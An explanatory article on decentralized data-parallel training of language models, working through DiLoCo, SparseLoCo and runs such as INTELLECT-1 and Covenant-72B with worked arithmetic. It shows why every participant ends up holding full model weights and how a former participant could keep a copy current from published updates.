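# Why Data-Parallel Training over the Internet Exposes a Model's Weights

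## What does it mean to train a model on other people's computers?

Decentralized training means training an AI model on computers that belong to several independent parties and exchange data over the internet. One group, the organizer, designs the model, writes the training code and chooses the data, and the participants supply the machines. A university may lend a rack of servers, while a hobbyist may lend a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Large AI companies instead train on many thousands of GPUs that they own or rent, in data centres with very fast cabling between the machines.

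### Weights, gradients and the training step

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Programmers design the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, but a training algorithm sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. Large models have billions of weights, and the biggest have hundreds of billions or more.

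Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer runs a batch of text through the model and obtains predictions, then compares them with the real text to get the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. Next it works backward through the layers to find the gradient, which has one entry for every weight and shows how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. Finally it moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight w with gradient g, the simplest rule is

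new w = w − η × g

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the organizer sets. Practical runs use more elaborate rules, but the structure is the same, and a large run repeats it hundreds of thousands of times. The gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so it is about as large as the model itself. Much of the difficulty of training over the internet follows from that.

A model's weights are the product of its training. Anyone who has them and knows the architecture can run the model on suitable hardware, without the training data or the months of computation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect models from theft, defines weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's chief information security officer said he probably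 spends almost half of his working time protecting "that one file". According to a paper discussed in the article, a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

The holder can also change the model through fine-tuning, a short period of further training that can adapt it to a new task or remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. A customer who only types questions into a company's website can do far less, and the company can monitor the customer's use or cut it off.

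### Closed and open-weight models

That difference in access separates closed models from open-weight ones. Only the owner of a closed model, and those the owner trusts, can obtain its weights, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Bengio and colleagues list several arrangements between complete secrecy and complete openness. Some companies offer a model only through their own application, others let outside programs send it requests, and some allow customers to fine-tune it on the company's servers. All of these models still count as closed, because the weights never leave the company. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight", since it usually implies that the developer has also released the training code and data under a permissive licence, which most open-weight developers have not done.

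Releasing weights is irreversible. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users adopt a later correction.

These categories suit a developer who alone holds the weights when training ends and then decides what to do with them, but they fit less well when a few dozen or a few hundred outsiders already have copies by then. Whether outsiders have copies depends largely on how the organizer divides the work.

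### Two ways to divide the work

In data-parallel training, every node trains its own full copy of the model, called a replica, on different data, and the nodes combine what they have computed. A node is one participant's machine or group of machines; some papers call it a peer or worker. Suppose two nodes start with a certain weight at 0.500 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first node processes a batch of news articles and computes a gradient of 0.2 for that weight, while the second processes a batch of computer code and computes 0.4. They exchange gradients, take the average, 0.3, and both move the weight to 0.470. The same happens to every other weight, so the two replicas remain identical and reflect both batches, although each node processed only one.

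In model-parallel training, each node holds only part of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research, a company that works on this approach, used it to train a model of 8.6 billion weights. The company split the model's layers into seven consecutive stages, and each contributing GPU machine hosted one. A batch of text entered at the first stage, whose output (the activations) went to a machine hosting the second, and so on until the seventh stage computed the loss. Gradient information then travelled back along the same route. Coordinating programs, which needed no GPU, carried the traffic between stages and held no weights. So no participant needed the whole model to do its part.

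The two methods combine easily. In the Pluralis run, several machines hosted copies of each stage and averaged their weights from time to time, which is data parallelism inside a model-parallel design. Meta divided the work in four ways at once to train its Llama 3 model of 405 billion weights on 16,384 GPUs. A company controls every machine in its own data centre, so it can choose between the methods purely on engineering grounds, balancing the memory of each chip against the traffic between chips.

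In training over the internet, the important unit is the participant, however many chips they have. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the organizers expected each participant to bring at least eight high-end GPUs, which split one replica among themselves. Each participant's GPUs together had to hold all 72 billion weights, though no single GPU had to.

### Distributed, decentralized, permissionless

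Writers on AI use "distributed" and "decentralized" almost interchangeably. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on the governance of these methods, proposes separating the terms. It defines distributed training as training across several physically distant sites with a central entity in charge, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. The main motive is electrical power, since several medium-sized sites are easier to supply than one enormous site. Decentralized training, as the paper defines it, uses computing power provided by a community and has no central coordinating entity. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect organized.

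The second definition contains two conditions, and most real runs meet only the first. Kryś and colleagues distinguish a central server that all updates pass through from an organization that assigns tasks and monitors the machines, and they write that no training protocol had yet removed every such form of central control. Two runs reported in 2026 also kept some central control. In the Covenant run, a validator scored participants' updates and chose which ones counted in each round. In the Pluralis run, a component called the Authorizer admitted newcomers, and only the company's own machines did the averaging; Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized". Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses "decentralized" more loosely still, applying it even to Microsoft or Google linking their own data centres.

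Who can copy a model depends more on who owns the machines than on whether there is a coordinator. A company that trains across five of its own sites keeps every replica on hardware it controls. When independent parties own the machines, the organizer may direct every step of the run but has no control over those parties' disks. It is therefore more useful to define decentralized training broadly, as training over the internet on machines owned by several independent parties, with or without a coordinator.

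Runs also differ in who may join. A permissioned run, such as INTELLECT-1, admits only participants whom the organizer has approved. A permissionless run, such as the Covenant and Pluralis runs, admits anyone who meets its technical conditions. These conditions can be demanding. Most individuals don't have eight high-end GPUs, and the Authorizer in the Pluralis run checked that each newcomer was running the right software. Such checks concern equipment and conduct during the run. Passing them doesn't mean that the organizer trusts a participant with the results, as being chosen as one of a few known partners might.

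### Why people train this way

The practical motive for training a model on other people's computers is to pool hardware. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organizations can spend. Yet much of the world's computing power lies outside the largest data centres. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips in December 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, of which the largest single sites hosted about 300,000, less than 2 per cent. Volunteers have pooled machines before. Folding@home, a project that simulates the motion of proteins, had some 280,000 GPUs at its peak.

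Most of the world's stock of chips is already in paid use, which limits how much of it a training run could attract. By the same Epoch estimate, the largest decentralized runs up to late 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest models of the day. Their scale had been growing by about 20 times a year, against 5 times for leading models. Even if both rates held, catching up would take about five and a half years.

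The other motive is independence from a few large companies. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) predicts that the value of large AI models will otherwise go to a handful of already huge firms, and sets out to build an open, publicly owned competitor. Long has a commercial interest in this claim as the founder of Pluralis, but people without one make a similar case. Kryś and colleagues say decentralized training could help counter concentrated power, but warn that it could also make oversight harder.

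The organizer's motive affects whether copies of the weights are a problem. Someone who wants independence from large companies will usually want everyone to have the finished model, so copies on many disks are welcome. An organizer who simply needs cheap hardware may want to sell access to the model afterwards, and would then not want others to have copies.

### The slow connection

Home and office connections are far slower than the wiring of a data centre, and this has shaped the methods more than anything else. Long compares about 200 megabits per second over the internet with about 500 gigabits per second inside a data centre, a factor of 2,500. Messages also take longer to arrive. A message between machines in a data centre takes a few microseconds, while a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

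Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for naive data parallelism, in which the nodes exchange complete gradients after every step. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, on home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. The training data amounted to 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which the developers processed in batches of about 63 million, so the run needed some 235,000 steps. At each step a node has to send and receive one number of 32 bits for every weight:

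2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days

235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

This estimate counts only the time spent transferring data, not the time spent computing. It illustrates the naive method, which nobody has proposed using. The conclusion also holds at Long's 200 megabits per second, where the transfers would still take about 1,500 years. Epoch also calculated how large a model could be if its nodes had to finish each exchange within ten minutes. At 60 megabits per second, the limit is about 600 million weights, very few by current standards.

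Unreliable machines are another problem. In conventional training, every machine has to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one slow machine delays all the others, and one that disconnects in the middle of an exchange can crash the whole run. Even on Meta's own cluster, Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and volunteers who switch off their computers at night would cause many more interruptions.

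Researchers have responded by sending less data and sending it less often. DiLoCo, the best-known data-parallel method for slow connections, lets each node train alone for up to several hundred steps before the nodes combine their changes. Cutting the traffic 500-fold would reduce Epoch's 5,000 years to ten, and also shortening each transmitted number from 32 bits to 4 would reduce it to a little over one. For model-parallel training, the Pluralis researchers compressed the activations passed between stages about a hundredfold. With either method, the organizer has to decide whether each participant's machine keeps the complete model or a fragment of it between exchanges. A company training in its own data centre holds the weights whichever it chooses, but when the computers belong to other people, the first question is who ends up holding them.

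## Why does every node need the full weights?

A data-parallel node computes gradients on its own, and the gradient for any one weight depends on the others, so a node that lacks part of the model cannot correctly train the part it has. This follows from the calculus of training, not from any choice of software, and a model with two weights is enough to show it.

### A gradient depends on all the weights

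The model multiplies an input x by a weight w1, and multiplies the result by a second weight w2:

y = w2 × w1 × x

Let w1 be 2, w2 be 3 and x be 1, so that the output y is 6. Suppose the right answer is 5. Half the squared error is a common measure of loss, and here it gives

loss = ½ × (y − 5)² = ½ × (6 − 5)² = 0.5

By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for w1 is the error multiplied by everything that multiplies w1 on the way to the output:

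gradient for w1 = (y − 5) × w2 × x = 1 × 3 × 1 = 3

The gradient for w2 is (y − 5) × w1 × x, which is 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step moves w1 to 1.97 and w2 to 2.98. The output falls from 6 to 5.87, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

A node needs w2 twice to find the gradient for w1, once to compute y and again as a factor in the gradient. Suppose a node holds only w1 and guesses that w2 is 1. Its prediction is then 2 instead of 6, its error is −3, and its gradient for w1 is −3, which is the right size but the wrong sign. The node would raise w1 when it should lower it. If it guessed 2.5, the gradient would be zero and the node would leave w1 unchanged.

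A node would need the full weights even if it trained only a few of them. In a longer chain of multiplications, the gradient for any weight contains the product of all the other weights. The same dependence holds between the layers of a language model, although the operations are more complicated. The earlier layers produce a given layer's input, and the later layers determine how its output affects the loss. To update a single layer in the middle, a node would still have to run its text forward through the whole model and then work backward from the loss to that layer.

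Two machines could also share the work. The machine with w1 would send its result, 2, to the machine with w2, which would compute the output and the error and send back the number 3. This arrangement is called model parallelism. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) uses it in a design where no participant ever has a full set of weights. Model parallelism requires a message in each direction for every batch of text. A data-parallel node has everything it needs on its own disks and chips, so it can work for minutes or hours without communicating with the others.

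Each node's copy also has to be current, because the nodes can only usefully average changes that they computed from the same starting weights. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that checked for this while scoring and paying participants in a permissionless run of a model with 1.2 billion weights. In every round, each participant sent two values from each tensor (a block of weights) of its local model. The run's validator compared them with its own copy and estimated how many update steps apart the two models were. The limit was three steps. Each time a participant failed the check, the validator cut one component of its score by a quarter. A participant with a falling score soon lost its place among the fifteen whose updates counted, so anyone who wanted to earn money from the run had to keep a replica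 in step with the shared model.

### One round of DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method from Google DeepMind for training a model on groups of machines with poor connections between them. The method adapts federated averaging, an older technique for training a model on many mobile phones without collecting their data. It uses two optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. The inner optimizer runs on each node at every step, and the outer optimizer runs once per round on the combined result.

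In the description of a round below, θ is the full list of the model's weights, k is the number of nodes and H is the number of steps in the round.

1. Every node i copies the global weights into its replica: θ_i = θ.
2. Every node takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss for its replica, and the inner optimizer updates the replica: θ_i ← InnerOpt(θ_i, gradient).
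3. Every node subtracts the weights it ended with from those it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient: Δ_i = θ − θ_i.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k) ÷ k.
5. The outer optimizer applies the average to the global weights. In the simplest case, θ_new = θ − α × Δ, where α is the outer learning rate.

The next round starts from θ_new. The pseudo-gradient acts like a gradient because, given the order of subtraction in step 3, subtracting it moves the weights in the direction the nodes moved them. However, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that it is generally not the gradient of any function.

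The following table works through one round for two nodes and a model of two weights, with an outer learning rate of 1.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Global weights at the start | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Node A after H steps | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| Node B after H steps | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Pseudo-gradient of node A | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Pseudo-gradient of node B | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mean pseudo-gradient | 0.15 | −0.05 |
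| New global weights | 0.85 | 2.05 |

Both nodes now discard the weights they ended with and load (0.85, 2.05). Each node's model reflects both nodes' data, though they exchanged no training data. With these settings, the new weights are the average of the two end points.

Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging performed poorly, and they obtained the best results with Nesterov momentum, a rule that also carries forward part of the movement of earlier rounds. The outer optimizer keeps a running total m, with one entry for every weight, and a constant β sets how slowly old movement fades:

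m ← β × m + Δ

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ + β × m)

They settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. If the table shows the first round of the run, m equals the mean pseudo-gradient, and the new weights are (0.8005, 2.0665).

In the original experiments, a central server carried out the outer step and sent the new weights to every node. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes an open-source version, written for Prime Intellect, that can run without a central server because the nodes exchange pseudo-gradients directly. Each node keeps two copies of the model, one that changes during training and one that preserves the weights from the start of the round, because it needs θ to compute θ − θ_i. Every node starts the next round with the full new weights in both designs, so the choice between them makes no difference to weight exposure.

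Organizers accept this design because it reduces model quality only slightly. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights on eight nodes that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The DiLoCo model reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training that used the same amount of computing and exchanged gradients at every step. A model that took eight times as many steps one after another did better, at 14.72, but needed eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 worsened perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. These models were tiny by current standards, so Charles and colleagues tested how the method scales. With eight nodes exchanging updates every 30 steps, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 per cent worse than ordinary data parallelism's for a model of 35 million weights, but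 only 1.1 per cent worse at 2.4 billion.

In another of the original experiments, Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of all the pseudo-gradients, as an unreliable network might. A node whose message was lost kept training from its own weights, which it could do only because it had a complete, working model. The final perplexity was only 2.1 per cent worse than with perfect communication, even when the nodes had very different kinds of text.

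### Smaller messages, same replica

DiLoCo can cut the traffic between nodes 500-fold, but that traffic consists of changes to the model, and exposure depends on what each node stores. DiLoCo nodes store more than ordinary data-parallel nodes, according to the memory comparison in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025). With AdamW, the usual inner optimizer for language models, an ordinary node stores the weights plus two running statistics for each weight, or three numbers per weight. DiLoCo adds the weights from the start of the round and the outer momentum, which makes five. For a model of 10 billion weights, at 32 bits per number, that is 200 gigabytes instead of 120.

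Full replicas also make small messages possible. Nodes can send each other brief lists of changes because every node already has the same weights to apply them to. Without those weights, the changes would be useless, like a list of corrections to a book the reader doesn't have.

SparseLoCo takes this furthest. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, designed it to shrink the pseudo-gradient itself, which in DiLoCo still has one entry for every weight. Each node r trains alone for H steps and forms its pseudo-gradient Δ_r as before, but sends only the largest entries, in very low precision. It saves the rest in a private buffer e_r, called the error feedback, and adds them to its pseudo-gradient in the next round:

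sent_r = Q(Top-k(β × e_r + Δ_r))

e_r ← β × e_r + Δ_r − sent_r

Top-k picks the k largest entries regardless of sign, Q rounds them to a few possible values, and β, here 0.95, makes the saved entries fade slowly. Every node then averages what the R participating nodes sent and updates the global weights:

Δ = (sent_1 + … + sent_R) ÷ R

θ_new = θ − α × Δ

Suppose a model has two weights and each node may send only one entry per round. In the first round a node's pseudo-gradient is (0.20, 0.05). Ignoring rounding, it sends 0.20 for the first weight and saves 0.05 for the second. In the next round its pseudo-gradient is (0.04, 0.03). The node adds 0.95 times the saved 0.05 to the second entry, which gives (0.04, 0.0775), so it sends 0.0775 for the second weight and saves 0.04 for the first. Small changes that persist are eventually sent. Sarfi and colleagues found that the buffer of saved values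 does much the same job as outer momentum, and SparseLoCo drops the momentum.

Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo in the Covenant-72B run, with 30 inner steps per round. They divided the weights into chunks of 4,096 and had each node send 64 entries per chunk, about 1.6 per cent. Each entry took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. The compression follows directly:

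uncompressed chunk: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed chunk: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

For a model of 72 billion weights, each node's message shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The run combined updates from at most 20 nodes per round, so each round changed less than a third of the weights, even if no two nodes picked the same entries. The nodes still needed the unchanged weights, because every gradient in the next round depended on them.

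Sarfi and colleagues also compared several methods on a model with 512 million weights, using eight nodes and, for the methods that train locally, 15 inner steps per round. The table gives the results, with total traffic calculated from the size and number of messages.

| Method | Size of one update | Number of exchanges | Total sent by each node | Final loss | Weights held by each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
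| Data-parallel, exchange at every step | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 | 512 million |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 | 512 million |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12 per cent of entries | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 | 512 million |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78 per cent of entries | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 | 512 million |

Between the first row and the third, the traffic falls almost 900-fold and the loss hardly changes. The last column never changes at all.

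In Streaming DiLoCo, the method whose memory use Douillard and Donchev's group counted, every node trains the full model, but the nodes exchange their changes one fragment, or group of layers, at a time. With two fragments, each synchronized every 100 steps, they might exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The connection therefore never has to carry the whole model's changes at once. The nodes also keep training during an exchange and send each entry in 4 bits. In simulations of models with up to 100 billion weights, nodes spent 95 per cent of their time computing with connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second to reach the same share.

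In between, each node trains every layer. When a combined fragment arrives, the node blends it with its own version of those layers, which it has kept training. The replicas may therefore never be exactly identical, but each is a complete model that its holder can run. The method does reduce the GPU memory needed, since the node can keep the round-start weights and the outer momentum in the computer's main memory and load one fragment at a time, but that main memory belongs to the same participant.

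A later variant, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), lets groups of machines train asynchronously, so that a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others. A central synchronizer reconciles their weights. Each group still needs the whole model to compute its own gradients.

### Following a run from its updates

Since small updates are enough to keep the nodes' replicas current, they are also enough for somebody who isn't training at all. Return to the two-node example with an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum. A person who has the starting weights (1.00, 2.00) and sees the mean pseudo-gradient (0.15, −0.05) can subtract one from the other and get (0.85, 2.05), exactly what the nodes have. More generally, someone who has the weights θ_s from round s and every combined update up to round T can compute

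θ_T = θ_s − α × (Δ_(s+1) + Δ_(s+2) + … + Δ_T)

If the organizer changes α during the run, the follower has to use the right value for each round. In the Covenant run, Lidin and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.65 late in training. The follower doesn't need training data or their own gradients, and only has to add and multiply lists of numbers.

If the run uses outer momentum, the follower also needs the running total m. Take the first round again with α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, which ended at (0.8005, 2.0665), and suppose that the mean pseudo-gradient in the second round is (0.10, 0.00). With the correct m, the first weight moves to about 0.58. A follower who assumed that m was zero would get 0.67, and the error would carry over into later rounds. But m is hard to keep from participants. Sarfi and colleagues note that typical implementations of DiLoCo store it on every replica. Even if a central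 server kept it, anyone with the weights from two consecutive rounds and the combined update between them could solve the momentum formula for m:

m = ((θ − θ_new) ÷ α − Δ) ÷ β

Putting in the first round's numbers gives (0.15, −0.05), the correct value.

*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues) describes a system that follows a run in this way to save a fresh checkpoint after every step of ordinary data-parallel training, so that a hardware failure wastes as little work as possible. Updates are deterministic, so the same weights, optimizer state and gradients always produce the same next version. Checkmate copies the combined gradients as they pass through the network switches and sends them to a separate group of "shadow" machines without GPUs, which apply them to their own copy of the model. In a test with 12 GPU machines and 4 shadow machines, the shadow machines kept up with every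 step, and training was about as fast as without checkpoints.

The researchers also estimated that following a run as large as Llama 3's would take 166,000 machine-hours without GPUs, or 128 ordinary servers running for 54 days. The training itself, on 16,384 GPUs for the same period, takes about 21 million GPU-hours. Following a DiLoCo run should take less, because there is one update to apply per round instead of one per step. The test shows that following a run takes little compute, but not that an outsider could get the updates, because Checkmate runs inside a single data centre, where its operators control the switches.

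Who can read the updates depends on how the nodes communicate. In the 2025 Gauntlet run, each participant wrote its pseudo-gradients to a cloud storage folder and posted the key for reading it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Everyone on the network could therefore read every contribution. The combined updates contained only signs, so each weight moved up or down by a fixed amount. Anyone with an earlier copy of the weights could apply these updates in order to compute the current ones. The run itself relied on this, which let the organizers save full checkpoints infrequently and let participants who had fallen behind catch up from the stored updates. The INTELLECT-1 run instead connected its nodes through an encrypted private network, which kept its updates from outsiders but not from the participants.

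A follower needs one complete copy of the weights to start from, because the updates contain only changes to the weights. The updates are most useful to a former participant, who leaves with a full replica and needs only continued access to the update traffic to keep it current. Excluding that person from the run doesn't make their copy go out of date unless the organizer also cuts off that access. If a follower misses an update, every version they compute afterwards will contain an error until they obtain a new checkpoint.

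### Many GPUs, one owner

A node usually divides its replica among several GPUs, as the Covenant participants did. The standard method, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), gives each GPU a slice of the weights and of the optimizer's statistics. With eight GPUs, each GPU's slice of the Covenant model had about 9 billion weights.

Each GPU in such a node stores only a slice of the model, but this doesn't keep the weights from the node, because the GPUs need each other's slices to compute. At every layer of every step, they gather the layer's slices from one another, compute with the whole layer and then discard what they don't need to keep. Very fast links inside the machine make this possible. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how each GPU exchanges pseudo-gradients only with the GPUs that hold the same slice on other nodes, and gets everything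 else from the other GPUs in its own machine.

Those neighbouring GPUs all belong to the same participant, who controls the machine's software and can save their slices to one disk at any time. The INTELLECT-1 software also kept the full weights, in slices, in each server's main memory between rounds to compute the next pseudo-gradient.

Sharding the weights would limit exposure only if the GPUs holding different slices had different owners. Those GPUs would then have to gather the slices over the internet at every layer of every training step, which is the kind of traffic that data parallelism between nodes is meant to avoid.

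### What a node does not get

Participants do not receive everything the run produces. For example, no node gets the other nodes' training data, because each trains on its own share and sends only changes to the weights. These changes still carry a trace of the data, which Gauntlet uses to catch participants who copy other people's work. The validator applies a participant's update and measures how much the loss falls, once on the data it assigned to that participant and once on randomly chosen data. An honest participant's update tends to lower the loss more on the assigned data. This comparison can also reveal whether a node trained on a given text, but only to someone who already has the text.

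The inner optimizers' statistics also stay private during normal rounds. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the weight's next step. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing these statistics in the original DiLoCo experiments. This tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement, so they let every replica keep its own. In SparseLoCo, each node also keeps its error-feedback buffer private, so other nodes can't see which small changes it has saved up.

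When the method averages all the pseudo-gradients, a node doesn't directly receive the others' individual results. With only two nodes, though, each can work out the other's. Node A in the example has its own pseudo-gradient, (0.10, −0.10), and the mean, (0.15, −0.05), so it can double the mean and subtract its own pseudo-gradient to get node B's, (0.20, 0.00). With more nodes, it can compute only the sum of the others' pseudo-gradients. In the Covenant run, participants downloaded one another's compressed updates individually, so each could see what every contributor had sent.

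Running the model requires none of these missing pieces. Further training uses optimizer statistics, but a node has its own, and a new optimizer can build up fresh ones. DiLoCo can start from any set of weights. In most of the original experiments, the eight replicas started from a single checkpoint that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Perplexity rose briefly while the learning rate warmed up again, then training continued as usual.

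## How does a newcomer get the weights, and what does copying them cost?

A node that is present when a run begins may not need to get the weights from anyone. An untrained model's weights are random numbers, and computers that run the same random-number generator from the same seed, or starting value, produce identical ones. CrowdGPT, a volunteer project, published untrained weights for its first model in 2026. According to its *Crowd-v1*, it generated them with seed 42 and supplied a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that participants can confirm they have the same version. These weights contain no knowledge of language, so nobody gains anything by copying them.

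Once the nodes have combined their first updates, the seed is no longer enough to reproduce the weights, because they now depend on training that many machines have done. Anyone who joins later has to copy the current weights, or else start from the initial random ones and apply every update since. Copying soon requires less data. In the Covenant-72B run, the updates from five rounds were larger than the complete model at 16 bits per weight.

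A newcomer who skipped this step would make the shared model worse. In the two-weight model of the last section, the right answer is 5. With weights (2, 3) the output is 6, and one training step gives a pseudo-gradient of (0.03, 0.02), which lowers both weights. Suppose the other nodes have meanwhile moved the shared model to (1.70, 2.94), where the output is 4.998 and needs almost no correction. A newcomer who still has (2, 3) sends (0.03, 0.02), which is the right change for its own copy. Subtracting it from the shared weights gives (1.67, 2.92) and an output of 4.88, which is further from 5 than before.

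Runs that pay participants for useful work have another reason to keep everyone on the same weights. While developing Gauntlet, the scoring system for permissionless runs, Lidin and colleagues tried letting participants' models drift somewhat from the validator's. This made it hard to tell whether an update had scored badly because it was poor or because the models differed, so they concluded that synchronized models were critical for comparing contributions.

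### INTELLECT-1: copying from another participant

In 2024, Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1, a permissioned run that trained a model of 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues report that 30 providers, both companies and individual supporters, lent machines in five countries on three continents. At most 14 nodes ran at once, each with eight H100 GPUs. Providers came and went, and a new node joined every few days.

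Each newcomer copied the weights and optimizer state directly from a node that was already training. The organizers didn't need a central store, because every active node had the complete model and could supply it. Jaghouar and colleagues list this among the reasons data-parallel training copes well with changing membership, though keeping a complete copy on every node also exposes the model.

The organizers tried two ways of transferring the weights. In the non-blocking version, the other nodes kept training while the newcomer downloaded. The newcomer then sat out the rest of the round and submitted a pseudo-gradient of zero when the nodes next combined their changes. In the blocking version, all nodes stopped training until the download had finished, so the newcomer began with exactly the same weights as the rest. Non-blocking transfers wasted less computing time and didn't make the training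 unstable, but the newcomers' loss rose briefly in their first steps. Since transfers were rare and took only 30 to 60 minutes, the organizers chose the blocking version. Pausing 13 nodes of eight GPUs for that long wastes 52 to 104 GPU-hours per newcomer.

Most of this download is useful only for training. For each weight, it contains the weight itself, AdamW's two statistics and the outer momentum, which comes to about 160 gigabytes if each number has 32 bits. Downloading it in 30 to 60 minutes takes roughly 360 to 710 megabits per second, near the lower end of the 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second that Jaghouar and colleagues report between nodes. Someone who only wanted to use the model could keep just the weights, which take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, an eighth of the full download.

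The organizers could also see quickly when a node left. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and after six seconds without one the others went on without it. This did not delete the files on the node's disks. With 30 providers and at most 14 nodes, at least 16 providers were outside the run at any moment, and those who had already taken part could have kept the weights from their last round.

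### Covenant-72B: copying from a shared store

Pausing for each newcomer is practical when a few dozen known partners arrive days apart. It works poorly for a permissionless run, because the organizer can't predict who will join or when. Covenant AI launched its Covenant-72B run in September 2025 on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose members contribute computing power to AI projects.

Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, describes how to join. As in the 2025 Gauntlet run, a participant uses the blockchain to post the key to a cloud storage folder. Nobody has to approve new participants. Late joiners and nodes that have fallen out of step load a checkpoint maintained by the leading validator, which is the one that has staked, or deposited, the most of the network's tokens.

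Newcomers load the model from a store, so the other nodes can keep training. If the run had paused for each of its at least 70 participants to download the model, which takes 38 minutes by the estimate below, the pauses would have added up to almost two days. Newcomers also copy less than in INTELLECT-1, because SparseLoCo has no outer momentum and replicas only need to have the weights in common. However, the arrangement depends heavily on the validator. Covenant AI reports that the model's size made the validator unstable, for example by causing it to run out of memory, and that this could push participants out of sync.

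Anyone could join, but few had the hardware to compete. Covenant AI put the minimum at eight B200 GPUs per participant. The B200 is a newer and faster Nvidia chip than the H100. Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24.4 active nodes per round, of which 16.9 contributed to the model. Gauntlet accepted at most 20 updates per round, and the organizers adjusted the rewards to keep slightly more nodes active than they needed, so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out. In an average round, seven or eight nodes trained the whole model for 20 minutes and had their work discarded. They still had the current weights and applied the combined update like everyone else.

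At least 70 participants contributed to the model over the whole run. The true number may be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted identities registered on the blockchain, and an identity can change owners. The figure also excludes anyone who loaded the checkpoint but never had an update accepted.

### Consilience and CrowdGPT

A run coordinated through a public blockchain isn't necessarily open to the public. The AI company Nous Research coordinates its Psyche network through Solana, another public blockchain. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche as a way for anyone to take part in training large models, but the first of two planned stages was a test network for approved participants. The first run there trained Consilience, a model of 40 billion weights. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls the run the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time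 by both model size and amount of data. Lidin and colleagues classify it as whitelisted, meaning that only participants on an approved list could join.

Consilience used DeMo, an optimizer that compresses updates so heavily that nodes can exchange them at every step. The training was still data-parallel, so each node needed all 40 billion weights, which take up 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

CrowdGPT has the opposite policy on access and a far smaller model. The program that participants run loads the weights from a single file, which the project publishes under the MIT licence, allowing almost any use. CrowdGPT recommends a 16-bit version of about 1.0 gigabytes. The project gives the model's size as 657,787,392 weights in one place and about 502 million in another. The listed architecture gives exactly the larger number, but the file size matches the smaller one, so the real download may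 be nearer 1.3 gigabytes. Either size takes less than a minute to download at 200 megabits per second.

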